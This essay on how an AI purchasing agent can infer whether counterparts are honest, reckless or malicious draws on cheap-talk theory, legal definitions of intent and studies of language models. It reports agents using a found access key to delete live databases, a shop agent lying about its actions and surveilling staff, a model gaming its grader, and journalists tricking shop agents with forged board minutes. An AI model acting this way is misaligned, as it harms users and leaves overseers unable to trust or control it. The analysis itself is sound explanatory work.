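Economists call talk cheap when lying carries no direct penalty and the listener can't verify what it hears. Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly report only a range containing the truth.

Suppose Alder's skill could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the retailer wants to give it jobs of matching difficulty. Harder jobs pay better, so Alder wants a job exactly 10 points above its skill, and it dislikes overshooting and undershooting that target equally. If the retailer believed exact figures, Alder would always add 10, so the retailer can't believe them. But Alder can credibly say "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at 30. The retailer answers "low" with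 a job of difficulty 15 and "high" with one of 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a skill of 30, Alder wants a job of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Below 30 it does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high". If Alder wanted jobs 25 or more points above its skill, no dividing line would work, and the retailer could learn nothing from what Alder said.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. When the speaker and listener have identical interests, the speaker can reveal everything. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the listener does no better than if the speaker had babbled. A saboteur claiming to want a deal is close to the second case.

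A listener can sometimes make it harder for a speaker to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a scale and verifiable claims, where a speaker can stay silent but can't lie, at the other. Between them are claims that are costly to falsify. A buyer who asks for a warranty or a test report moves a supplier's claim that its goods are sound away from cheap talk. Even spending that benefits nobody can help. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work that found that the option to burn money can let a speaker convey more.

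### Poor ability or bad will

The examples so far have assumed that a counterpart does what it means to do. If it may also make mistakes, the observer has to infer its competence and intent together. In the model that Baker and colleagues used, the parameter β sets how reliably an agent picks the best action for its goal. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes and takes the one that is two steps longer for goal A but two steps shorter for goal B. The likelihood ratio in favour of B is e^(2β). For a precise agent with β = 2, the ratio is about 55, so the choice is strong evidence for B. For a clumsy one with β = 0.2, it is only about 1.5. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the same framework to agents with limited planning ability, which may fail because their plans are poor.

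The table shows a joint inference about a supplier that has just failed at a job. The starting shares and failure rates are invented.

| Kind of supplier | Probability before | Chance of failing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and honest | 72% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Weak and honest | 18% | 40% | 45% |
| Able and hostile | 8% | 50% | 25% |
| Weak and hostile | 2% | 60% | 7.5% |

The failure raises the probability of hostility from 10 to 32.5 per cent, but honest weakness is still the most likely explanation. Proof of skill is normally reassuring, but after a failure it makes hostility more likely. If the purchasing agent learns that the supplier is able, only the two "able" rows remain, and the probability of hostility rises to 53 per cent. If it learns instead that the supplier is weak, the probability falls to 14 per cent.

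The direction of errors can distinguish dishonesty from carelessness better than their number. Suppose a supplier's invoices contain ten mistakes, nine of them in its own favour. If honest mistakes fall either way with equal chance, this pattern has a probability of about 1 per cent. If a supplier that pads its bills makes errors in its own favour 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 39 per cent. The pattern is then about 40 times as likely under padding, which raises a 10 per cent suspicion of padding to 82 per cent. But a careless honest supplier may notice and correct the mistakes that cost it money before it sends the bill. If 70 per cent of its remaining errors are in its favour, the pattern is only 3.2 times as likely under padding, and the suspicion rises to 26 per cent.

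Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that people often act from habit, so an observer who treats every action as a means to a goal will misread them. Software can have something like habits too, since an agent instructed to refuse the first two offers will refuse them whatever its owner hopes to achieve. Promises need similar care. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a player's reputation can suffer if it makes promises before knowing what it will be able to do, even if it keeps them whenever it can.

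### Do language models discount self-interested speech?

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. They then saw another player's estimate, either given as deliberate advice or obtained by spying. Both models moved their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do, and moved them further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. But when the models reasoned step by step, they moved further towards the other player's estimate, by more than 60 per cent in three of four cases, compared with 34 to 37 per cent for people.

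The second experiment compared models with a rational listener, who assumes that a speaker weighs up two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. Suppose a worthless product would cost the buyer $50 and earn the speaker a $100 commission. The joint reward of recommending it is 100 − 150λ, which is positive whenever λ is below two-thirds. With a $10 commission, the joint reward is positive only when λ is below one-sixth. A large commission therefore makes even a fairly kind speaker's recommendation weak evidence that the product is good.

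The models received recommendations about finance, property and medicine from sixteen speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. Each model rated the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives, and how good it thought the recommended option was. The researchers compared the last rating with the one the rational listener would derive from the other two. For four large models, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was deciding for itself but −0.14 when it was advising a user, which is the position a purchasing agent is in.

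The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations nearly vanished, and adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives only partly restored them.

| Model | Controlled recommendations | YouTube adverts | Adverts with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
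| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The fit was generally worse for long adverts than for short ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted the models. These correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, so a low correlation doesn't show that the model believed the advert. The adverts also all came from paid speakers, whose motives probably varied less than those of the sixteen invented speakers. That alone could have lowered the correlations.

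Newer models still follow bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best listing in an online market, and picking a code change that fixes a security hole. Without advice, the models solved 67 to 74 per cent of the tasks on average. Advice from a malicious model cut this by 41 percentage points, while helpful advice raised it by 20. The study used only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough.

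Yet the models could usually recognise bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions malicious advisers recommended at −0.47 on average, compared with 0.54 for those helpful advisers recommended. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trust advisers naively and don't evaluate the advice unless prompted to.

They therefore built a system that always performs this evaluation. One query extracts the action that the adviser wants, another rates that action with the adviser's words withheld, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The system treats a low rating as evidence of malice and uses a Bayesian update to lower λ, its estimate of the adviser. It follows the adviser over its own choice only when λ exceeds τ, the agent's estimated success rate when working alone. Under malicious advice, the system recovered 36 of the 41 lost points, compared with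 18 for a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative.

When the advice was helpful, the system reduced performance by 17 points and the warning reduced it by 16. The way the system updates λ explains much of its loss. If λ starts at 0.5, a recommendation rated at 0.5 raises it only to 0.56, so an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time alone will ignore the recommendation. The system also can't separate intent from competence, because an honest adviser with poor judgment lowers λ just as a malicious one does.

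Models may also start with the wrong assumptions about motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared motive ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with those of human participants, and found that the models attributed less malice and more virtue than people did. In *Trilemma* (2026), each agent represented an employee with private preferences. In 62 runs, an agent considered whether another employee secretly wanted to avoid a colleague called Bob, usually because its own employee did. This kind of guess works when the counterpart resembles the observer, but an honest agent that reasons this way will underestimate how many saboteurs it meets. *CollabSim* (2026) found that cooperating agents agreed less about a partner's intentions than about the state of the task, especially when they held private information.

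*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi et al., 2026) tested how models respond to claims they can't check. Simulated users challenged the answers of seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro were best at telling right challenges from wrong ones, and gave way to a wrong user in at most 25 per cent of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not the user was right. When the user cited a textbook that the models couldn't look up, five models gave way more readily, and four of those five became worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. This happened even though the textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

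Models that gave way in an argument did not always act unsafely. When the same models handled requests to change a customer's account, five of them, including Llama, never made a change without valid verification. Ministral 3B made the change in 36 per cent of the unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority.

Telling models to change an answer only for reasons that survive a re-check mostly made them less likely to change their answers, whether or not the user was right. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99 to 38 per cent.

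## Telling recklessness from error and malice

When Cedar, the skilled bidder that works without a backup, destroys a client's records, the result is the same empty database that a clumsy bidder or a saboteur would have left. Criminal lawyers have long had to distinguish these cases, and their definitions apply fairly well to software.

### The legal definition

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have adapted for their own criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. A person causes harm purposely if the harm is their aim, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from ordinary standards of conduct.

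A counterpart acts with malice when it does harm on purpose. Incompetence is a lack of skill rather than a state of mind, so it does not belong on the same scale as malice. An unskilled bidder that could not have known about a danger is not even negligent, though one that never read the manual may be.

No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) points out that a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone. A proper purpose can also justify a substantial risk. *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains Hawaii's version of the rule, quotes the example of surgery.

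To judge carelessness, American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, which calls for a precaution when its cost is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Cedar's $10 backup would prevent an expected loss of $400, 40 times its cost, so the risk is unjustified. Courts usually have to guess at these quantities, but *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply them.

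### Formal versions for software

Ashton's 2021 paper turns the legal idea of intent into conditions that a program can meet. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, and estimates that the action can cause it. It must also either aim at the result or have had an alternative less likely to cause it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away, expecting to miss, still intends the death if the bullet hits.

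The clause about alternatives reflects how courts infer what someone intended from what they chose to do, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But taken literally, the clause also covers Cedar, which could have made a backup and foresaw what might happen without one. Cedar would then count as intending to destroy the records, even though it gains nothing when a run stops partway.

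Another of Ashton's conditions, that an agent intends anything that must happen for its plan to succeed, separates the two better. *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (Ashton, 2022) calls this the omelette requirement and classes whatever else the action causes as a side effect. Losing the records is necessary for a saboteur's plan to succeed but not for Cedar's. Some side effects are still as bad as intended harm. If someone bombs a plane for the insurance money, the deaths are not the aim but are virtually certain. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) works on defining this case in causal models. The harm Cedar risked had a one in fifty chance of happening, which is far from virtually certain.

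Ashton doesn't formally define recklessness, but supplies the main parts of a definition. The agent's own model of the world determines what it foresaw, and an outside standard determines which risks are acceptable. Combining these with the Hand formula gives a usable test. Let B be what a shortcut saves, L the loss to everyone if it goes wrong, and p the agent's own estimate of the probability that it will.

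- If p × L is less than B, the agent believed the shortcut was worth taking. If the true risk was much higher, it made an error.
- If p × L is greater than B and the agent went ahead without needing the loss, it was reckless.
- If the agent wanted the loss, or needed it for its plan, it was malicious.

If Cedar sincerely believed that only one run in 10,000 destroyed records, it would expect a loss of $2, and skipping a $10 backup would be an error. The models that accepted losing contracts in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues (2025) mostly made this kind of error, since their choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates of success. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a related quantity, the harm that an agent's own internal model predicts from a decision, compared with a baseline that would have caused no harm. For Cedar, the natural baseline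 is the same run with a backup.

An agent could escape this test by never estimating the risk. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) closes this loophole for organisations that use AI. It treats deploying a high-stakes system without any validation as an example of recklessness, and failing to build a way to discover flaws as negligence. So Cedar's owner may be reckless even if the model that runs Cedar has no estimate of the danger.

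### Why results hide recklessness

Suppose a shortcut saves 2 units on each job but has a 5 per cent chance each time of destroying 1,000. Its expected loss is 50 units per job, or 25 times what it saves. An agent has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of using it ten times without destroying anything.

If one bidder in ten takes this shortcut and the others never lose anything, ten clean results lower the probability that a given bidder takes it only from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. The expected loss on the next job is still about 3 units, more than the precaution would cost. A buyer who compares bidders by price as well as results will do even worse, because a reckless bidder that passes on its savings will, in six trials out of ten, finish with the same perfect record as its careful rival and a bill 20 units lower.

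Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out. It makes Cedar look better than it is after a lucky run, and makes a careful bidder look worse when its backup disk happens to fail along with the database. Ashton's conditions for intent guard against this because they apply at the moment of acting and don't depend on success. Recklessness should be judged the same way, since Cedar took the same gamble in the forty-nine runs that ended well as in the one that didn't.

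Once the purchasing agent knows what Cedar knew and did, a loss is no further evidence that Cedar was reckless, but it may still show that the risk was greater than anyone thought. For example, three losses in ten jobs would be a good reason to abandon an estimate of one in fifty.

### Evidence from the process

Checking once how a bidder works can be more informative than a long run of results. Suppose 90 per cent of reckless bidders skip the backup, 5 per cent of careful ones forget it, and the bidder has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless. A server log that shows no backup has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises that chance to 67 per cent. A log that shows a backup lowers it from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, a much larger drop than ten clean results produce.

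Recklessness differs from honest error in that the reckless agent knew about the danger. If a bidder's plan mentions interrupted runs, or the bidder dismissed an on-screen warning, that is good evidence that it knew. The purchasing agent can also create such evidence by telling every bidder about the danger before work starts. A bidder that didn't already know will usually make a backup once told. Cedar already knew, so telling it is unlikely to change what it does.

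A skipped check is ambiguous evidence of recklessness, because ignorant agents skip checks too. It is stronger evidence when the check takes very little effort and the next step is irreversible. Checking whether a server holds live or test data takes seconds, and it is hard to think of an honest estimate of the risk that would justify deleting everything without doing so. An agent that works on a copy, or moves records aside before erasing them, has allowed for being wrong, which is evidence against both recklessness and malice.

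Who would bear the loss also matters. Skipping the backup suits Cedar because the loss would fall on the retailer. If Cedar had agreed to cover the whole loss and still made no backup, ignorance would be a more likely explanation, because a bidder that understood the risk would be risking its own money.

Reports of near misses reveal a risk long before a disaster does. Suppose the connection drops in one run out of five, and one drop in ten destroys the records, which gives Cedar's overall rate of one in fifty. Over ten jobs, the chance of a disaster is 18 per cent, but the chance of at least one dropped connection is 89 per cent. If a bidder reports the drops, its client can discover the danger without first losing records. Hiding them doesn't prove that the bidder wants to do harm, since it may be protecting its reputation. The purchasing agent should check the server's log for drops where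 it can, because a bidder can leave them out of its own log.

### Four explanations for an empty database

Suppose a new bidder has just lost all 50,000 of the retailer's records. Before the job, the purchasing agent believed that 81 per cent of bidders were careful, 12 per cent didn't know that interrupted runs destroy records, 6 per cent knew but recklessly made no backup, and 1 per cent wanted to do damage. Careful bidders lose the records in one job in 1,000, when the backup fails too. Unaware and reckless bidders lose them in one job in 50, and malicious ones in one job in ten. All these figures are invented.

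The purchasing agent then reads the bidder's working notes, which repeat a warning about interrupted runs and show no backup. A careful bidder would never leave such notes. Suppose that, among bidders that lose the records, 60 per cent of reckless ones would leave them, as would 30 per cent of malicious ones and 5 per cent of unaware ones, which would have copied out the warning without using it. The agent then learns that the bidder reported the loss at once and that the server's log confirms a broken connection. Both would be true of 80 per cent of unaware bidders, 60 per cent of reckless ones and 10 per cent of malicious ones.

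| Explanation | Before the job | After the loss | After the notes | After the prompt report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but unlucky | 81% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaware of the danger | 12% | 44% | 11% | 17% |
| Reckless | 6% | 22% | 63% | 77% |
| Malicious | 1% | 18% | 26% | 5% |

Based on the loss alone, ignorance was the most likely explanation, but the notes changed that. The prompt report then almost ruled out malice. The retailer only needs to warn an unaware bidder before the next job. A reckless bidder has already had that warning, so the retailer must keep it away from the only copy of the data. The retailer should give a malicious bidder no data at all.

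### How often models guess

There is no standard measure of how reckless different models are. The nearest thing with figures for many models may be how often they answer questions when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right:

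guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | not given | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from the firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

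These differences are large, but they are only a proxy for recklessness. A model that wrongly believes it knows the answer is overconfident, not reckless, and the rate counts both. A wrong quiz answer also does no damage, so a model that guesses on a quiz might still be careful with a live database. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates, and a model can get a low rate just by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

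The guessing rate also leaves out how much a model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. That is more than half of the 21 it doesn't answer correctly, so its guessing rate is close to that of the GPT-6.2 models. A client who asks it random questions would still see few wrong answers.

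### Incidents and tests

Agents have destroyed real data several times in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April an agent built on the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) gives more detail. The agent, which ran on a Claude Opus model, was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS when it found a cloud access key in the code. It used the key to reach and delete the live database, and the backups were lost too. Its use of a key it had merely come across suggests that it went beyond its instructions, and would suggest this even if no data had been lost. Its apology is not evidence of reliability, because an unreliable agent could apologise just as easily.

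Another case looks more like error. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The model reported its own fault, and backups saved only part of the data. A model that wrongly believes it is using a test database is not being reckless with the live one, unless it has reason to doubt that belief and skips an easy check.

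Sometimes the person who grants an agent access takes the greater risk. Landymore's (2026) *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had unsupervised access to the production server. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

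Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in these risks. The count alone doesn't show how often agents cause damage, since that depends on how many jobs they did. It also leaves out shortcuts that did no harm.

Testers can observe an agent's conduct whether or not an accident follows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it respects warnings, and a purchasing agent would want this kind of evidence about Cedar. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) covers a benchmark in which leading models controlled a robot arm and carried out dangerous physical tasks. The highest rate was 97 per cent, but a model that recognised the doll as a doll may have seen little danger in stabbing it.

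Users' impressions of everyday work include Mowshowitz's (2026) judgment, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra often drifts beyond what its user meant. Mowshowitz linked this to its skill at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. An agent like that may not want to take risks, but it would have little reason to avoid one that its grader can't see.

### Can a language model be reckless?

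In law, recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and it is unclear whether a language model is aware of anything. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) faces a similar problem with intent, which on one legal account requires a belief that the action might bring about the result. Some programs learn purely from reward and have no model of the world to predict consequences with, so the paper concedes that calling their learned tendencies "beliefs" may stretch the word. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts modern agents with older ones that stored their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so that anyone with access could read them.

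Language models can describe a danger, but the description may not affect what they do. Robinson and colleagues found that models usually recognised bad advice when asked about it but followed it when they were not asked.

A court that wants to punish someone has to take this objection seriously, but the purchasing agent only needs to predict what Cedar will do with the next database. It can treat a bidder as aware of a danger if the bidder names the danger when asked, or guards against it when its own money is at stake. Two bidders that behave alike in all such conditions will skip the same backups, so the retailer needs the same precaution against both, whatever either experiences. *Operational Agency* takes a similar approach for the courts, using observable proxies for intent, foresight and the standard of care.

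The conditions must include a direct question just before the irreversible step. Some bidders know about the danger but don't take it into account unless prompted, and the question may be enough to get them to make a backup. Cedar would answer the question correctly and still run the job without a backup.

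## Judging human counterparts

The retailer's purchasing agent also deals with people, such as freelance data cleaners, suppliers' sales staff and colleagues who forward invoices. Bayes' rule applies to them in the same way, but the agent has less evidence about them. The agent can give Alder 200 trial merges in a few minutes and learn more from other copies of the same model. A freelancer has no copies and may do only three jobs a year. If all three go well, the Beta formula gives an estimated success rate of 0.80, with a 95 per cent range from 0.40 to 0.99.

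With such a short record, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the agent believes that one group of freelancers gets nine jobs in ten right and another gets six in ten, and it gives each belief the weight of ten imaginary jobs. After three perfect jobs, the agent's estimate is 0.92 for a freelancer from the first group and 0.69 for one from the second. If each had done a hundred jobs and got 95 right, the estimates would be 0.95 and 0.92. A mistaken belief about a group therefore does the most harm to people the agent has barely dealt with.

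Judging Alder by the failures of other agents built on its model is sensible and wrongs nobody. But judging a freelancer by sex or religion holds one person responsible for what strangers did. Many countries forbid such judgments in hiring and lending, even where group averages differ. The agent should base its prior on things relevant to the job, such as the freelancer's training and earlier work.

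People may also treat software worse than they treat each other. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when an AI made the other side's decisions. Figures on how often people cheat one another may therefore understate how often they will cheat an agent.

### Principals and third parties

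A person who writes to an agent may be its principal, someone who speaks for the principal, or a third party such as a customer. The agent owes its principal loyalty, which means following lawful instructions, looking after the principal's money and admitting its own mistakes. It owes third parties honesty and fair dealing. It shouldn't lie to a supplier, break a promise or accuse anyone without evidence, but it doesn't have to obey a customer or give a discount just because the customer wants one.

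An agent's duty to be fair is greatest when it has power over someone's income. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had an agent called Luna run a shop in San Francisco and hire its staff. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). That record proves the lateness but not its cause, which a fair employer would ask about. Luna took weeks to act because the staff handbook it had written was no longer in its memory. Workers can't know what standard they have to meet if their manager enforces rules only when it remembers them.

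Some safeguards were in place. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna first gave repeated warnings, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Andon Labs was the workers' formal employer and guaranteed their pay.

Checking on people can harm them. Reading Cedar's server logs doesn't harm Cedar, but watching a shop assistant all day invades their privacy. An AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists Luna's faults as including surveillance of employees and lying about what it had done in the shop.

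### How models weigh a person's qualities

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) tested whether language models judge people by competence, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in the 1995 model. The paper has since appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*.

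Five models read short descriptions of people and made a decision about each person. Depending on the scenario, the model rated its trust in a senior manager, set the size of a loan or a donation to a user's friend, or chose how many days to travel with a guide or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. The descriptions made each of the three qualities high or low and varied the person's gender, age and religion, which gave 144 versions of each scenario. Each model responded to every version 12 times, for a total of 43,200 runs across the five scenarios. About 1,000 people answered the same questions, roughly 200 per scenario.

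After deciding, the models rated the person's competence, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 5. For GPT-5, each extra point of competence added $16,524 to the loan and each point of integrity added $9,902. Each point of benevolence reduced the loan by $1,905 when the other ratings stayed the same. Two other models and the human participants also lent significantly less to more benevolent applicants.

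The models were much more consistent than people. The ratings and demographic details together explained 84 per cent of the variation in GPT-5's babysitting hours, but only 21 per cent in people's. The models also distinguished more sharply between the three qualities. In the loan scenario, the correlation between ratings of benevolence and integrity was 0.87 for people and between 0.48 and 0.72 for the models. This distinction is useful in a judging agent because a kind borrower who hides debts calls for different precautions from a cold but honest one.

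However, the descriptions made the task easy because they stated each person's qualities explicitly. Lerman and Dover also caution that the models rated these qualities in the same conversation as the decision, which could have inflated the link between the ratings and the decision. A model's stated trust also may not predict its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested models both by asking whom they trusted and by showing them examples of how the algorithms and the experts had performed.

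### Demographic bias

Bias was strongest where money was involved. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the loan, with the three quality ratings held constant. Chance could explain the figures in brackets.

| Who decided | Man, not woman | Aged 60, not 20 | Jewish, not Christian | Muslim, not Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +$5,415 | +$23,155 | (+$3,017) | −$6,156 |
| GPT-4o mini | +$2,676 | +$16,626 | +$1,749 | −$4,955 |
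| o3-mini | +$7,302 | +$34,683 | +$13,860 | (−$554) |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +$1,912 | +$10,788 | +$2,619 | (−$275) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +$7,684 | +$14,517 | +$13,094 | (+$925) |
| People | (−$4,270) | (−$4,174) | (+$4,518) | (+$3,746) |

All five models lent more to men and to older applicants. For GPT-5, being 60 instead of 20 increased the loan by as much as 1.4 extra points of competence did. The models had already read a description of how competent the applicant was, so they had less reason to use age as a clue to experience. In the donation scenario, all five models also gave more to 60-year-olds than to 20-year-olds, by between $96 and $1,684. The manager and babysitter scenarios showed little bias.

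Lerman and Dover conclude that the models were more biased than people. The difference is large for age, but the comparison is weaker than it looks for gender and religion, because only 201 people judged the loan and their answers varied so much that a real gap of $4,000 could have gone unnoticed. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have different biases.

Even among these five, the size of each bias varied so much that a firm can't assume its own model matches the average. It can test the model by submitting the same application twice with only the gender, age or religion changed. Deleting these details from an application before submitting it also helps, though a first name or graduation year can reveal them.

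### Hidden qualities and visible cues

Outside an experiment, an agent isn't given a description of a person's integrity. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, studied what an agent could observe instead. They call a person's hidden qualities krypta and the behaviour that reveals them manifesta. The agent needs to work out from the manifesta whether a person can do a task and whether they will.

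In an online experiment, 54 people spent ten minutes fetching products in a simple simulated supermarket for two software agents, X and Z. Participants could help only one agent at a time, and could give up or falsely report that they had collected a product. A false report earned the participant the same 10 personal points as a real delivery, but lost the team 5 points.

The researchers used speed as a cue to ability, favouring agent X as a cue to benevolence towards it, and the rate of false reports as a cue to integrity. They then compared these cues with participants' ratings of themselves. Favouritism correlated with self-rated benevolence at 0.3. The honesty measure correlated with self-rated integrity at only 0.1, but hardly anyone lied, so honesty barely varied between participants. Participants were on a call with the experimenter throughout, which may have kept them honest. An agent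 that watches people openly could likewise see good behaviour that would end when it stopped watching.

The participants' own goals may have mattered more than their attitude to the agents. Of the 50 people asked, 39 said they tried to collect as many products as possible, about half said they picked the ones that looked easiest, and only two said they aimed to help agent X in particular. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that an agent should estimate how much effort a task takes a person and what they get out of it. They didn't test whether such estimates predict behaviour better, but the estimates would prevent some unfair conclusions. For example, if a colleague keeps putting off the purchasing agent's request to check 500 addresses, the most likely reason is that the job is tedious.

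### An agent runs the office shop

People have put several shopkeeping agents under heavy pressure. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Its customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into numerous discount codes over Slack. It also gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

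Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, attributes much of this to training models to be helpful. Claudius made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice", in effect giving its customers the deference it owed to its principal.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Weekly losses largely disappeared. Customers were also growing tired of haggling, which may explain some of the improvement.

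A second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's manager and was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

### False claims of authority

The changes did less to protect Claudius from people who claimed authority. During a vote on the new manager's name, one employee said that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name a colleague had suggested. Claudius believed this without evidence. The employee then proposed "Big Mihir", after that colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

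Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* deceived two versions of Claudius, as Joanna Stern recounts in an article that To Vima republished. A colleague of hers told the first version that it was breaking a company rule and must stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero. The second version, with Seymour in charge, resisted for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs said that the long history of messages might have overloaded the model, and Anthropic added that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones it offers customers.

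The people involved in these tricks really were employees of the two companies, but they lacked the authority they claimed, so checking their identities would not have stopped any of the tricks. An agent has to ask both who is writing and whether that person is allowed to give the order.

An agent can rarely answer the second question from text alone. Anyone with a language model can produce convincing board minutes, so such minutes have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The agent learns much more by asking its principal through a channel that the claimant doesn't control. Suppose the principal would confirm 95 per cent of genuine orders and, through carelessness, 1 per cent of false ones. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 95 and raises the agent's confidence that the order is genuine from 50 to 99 per cent. Seymour couldn't provide this check, because it had no separate source of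 information about the board.

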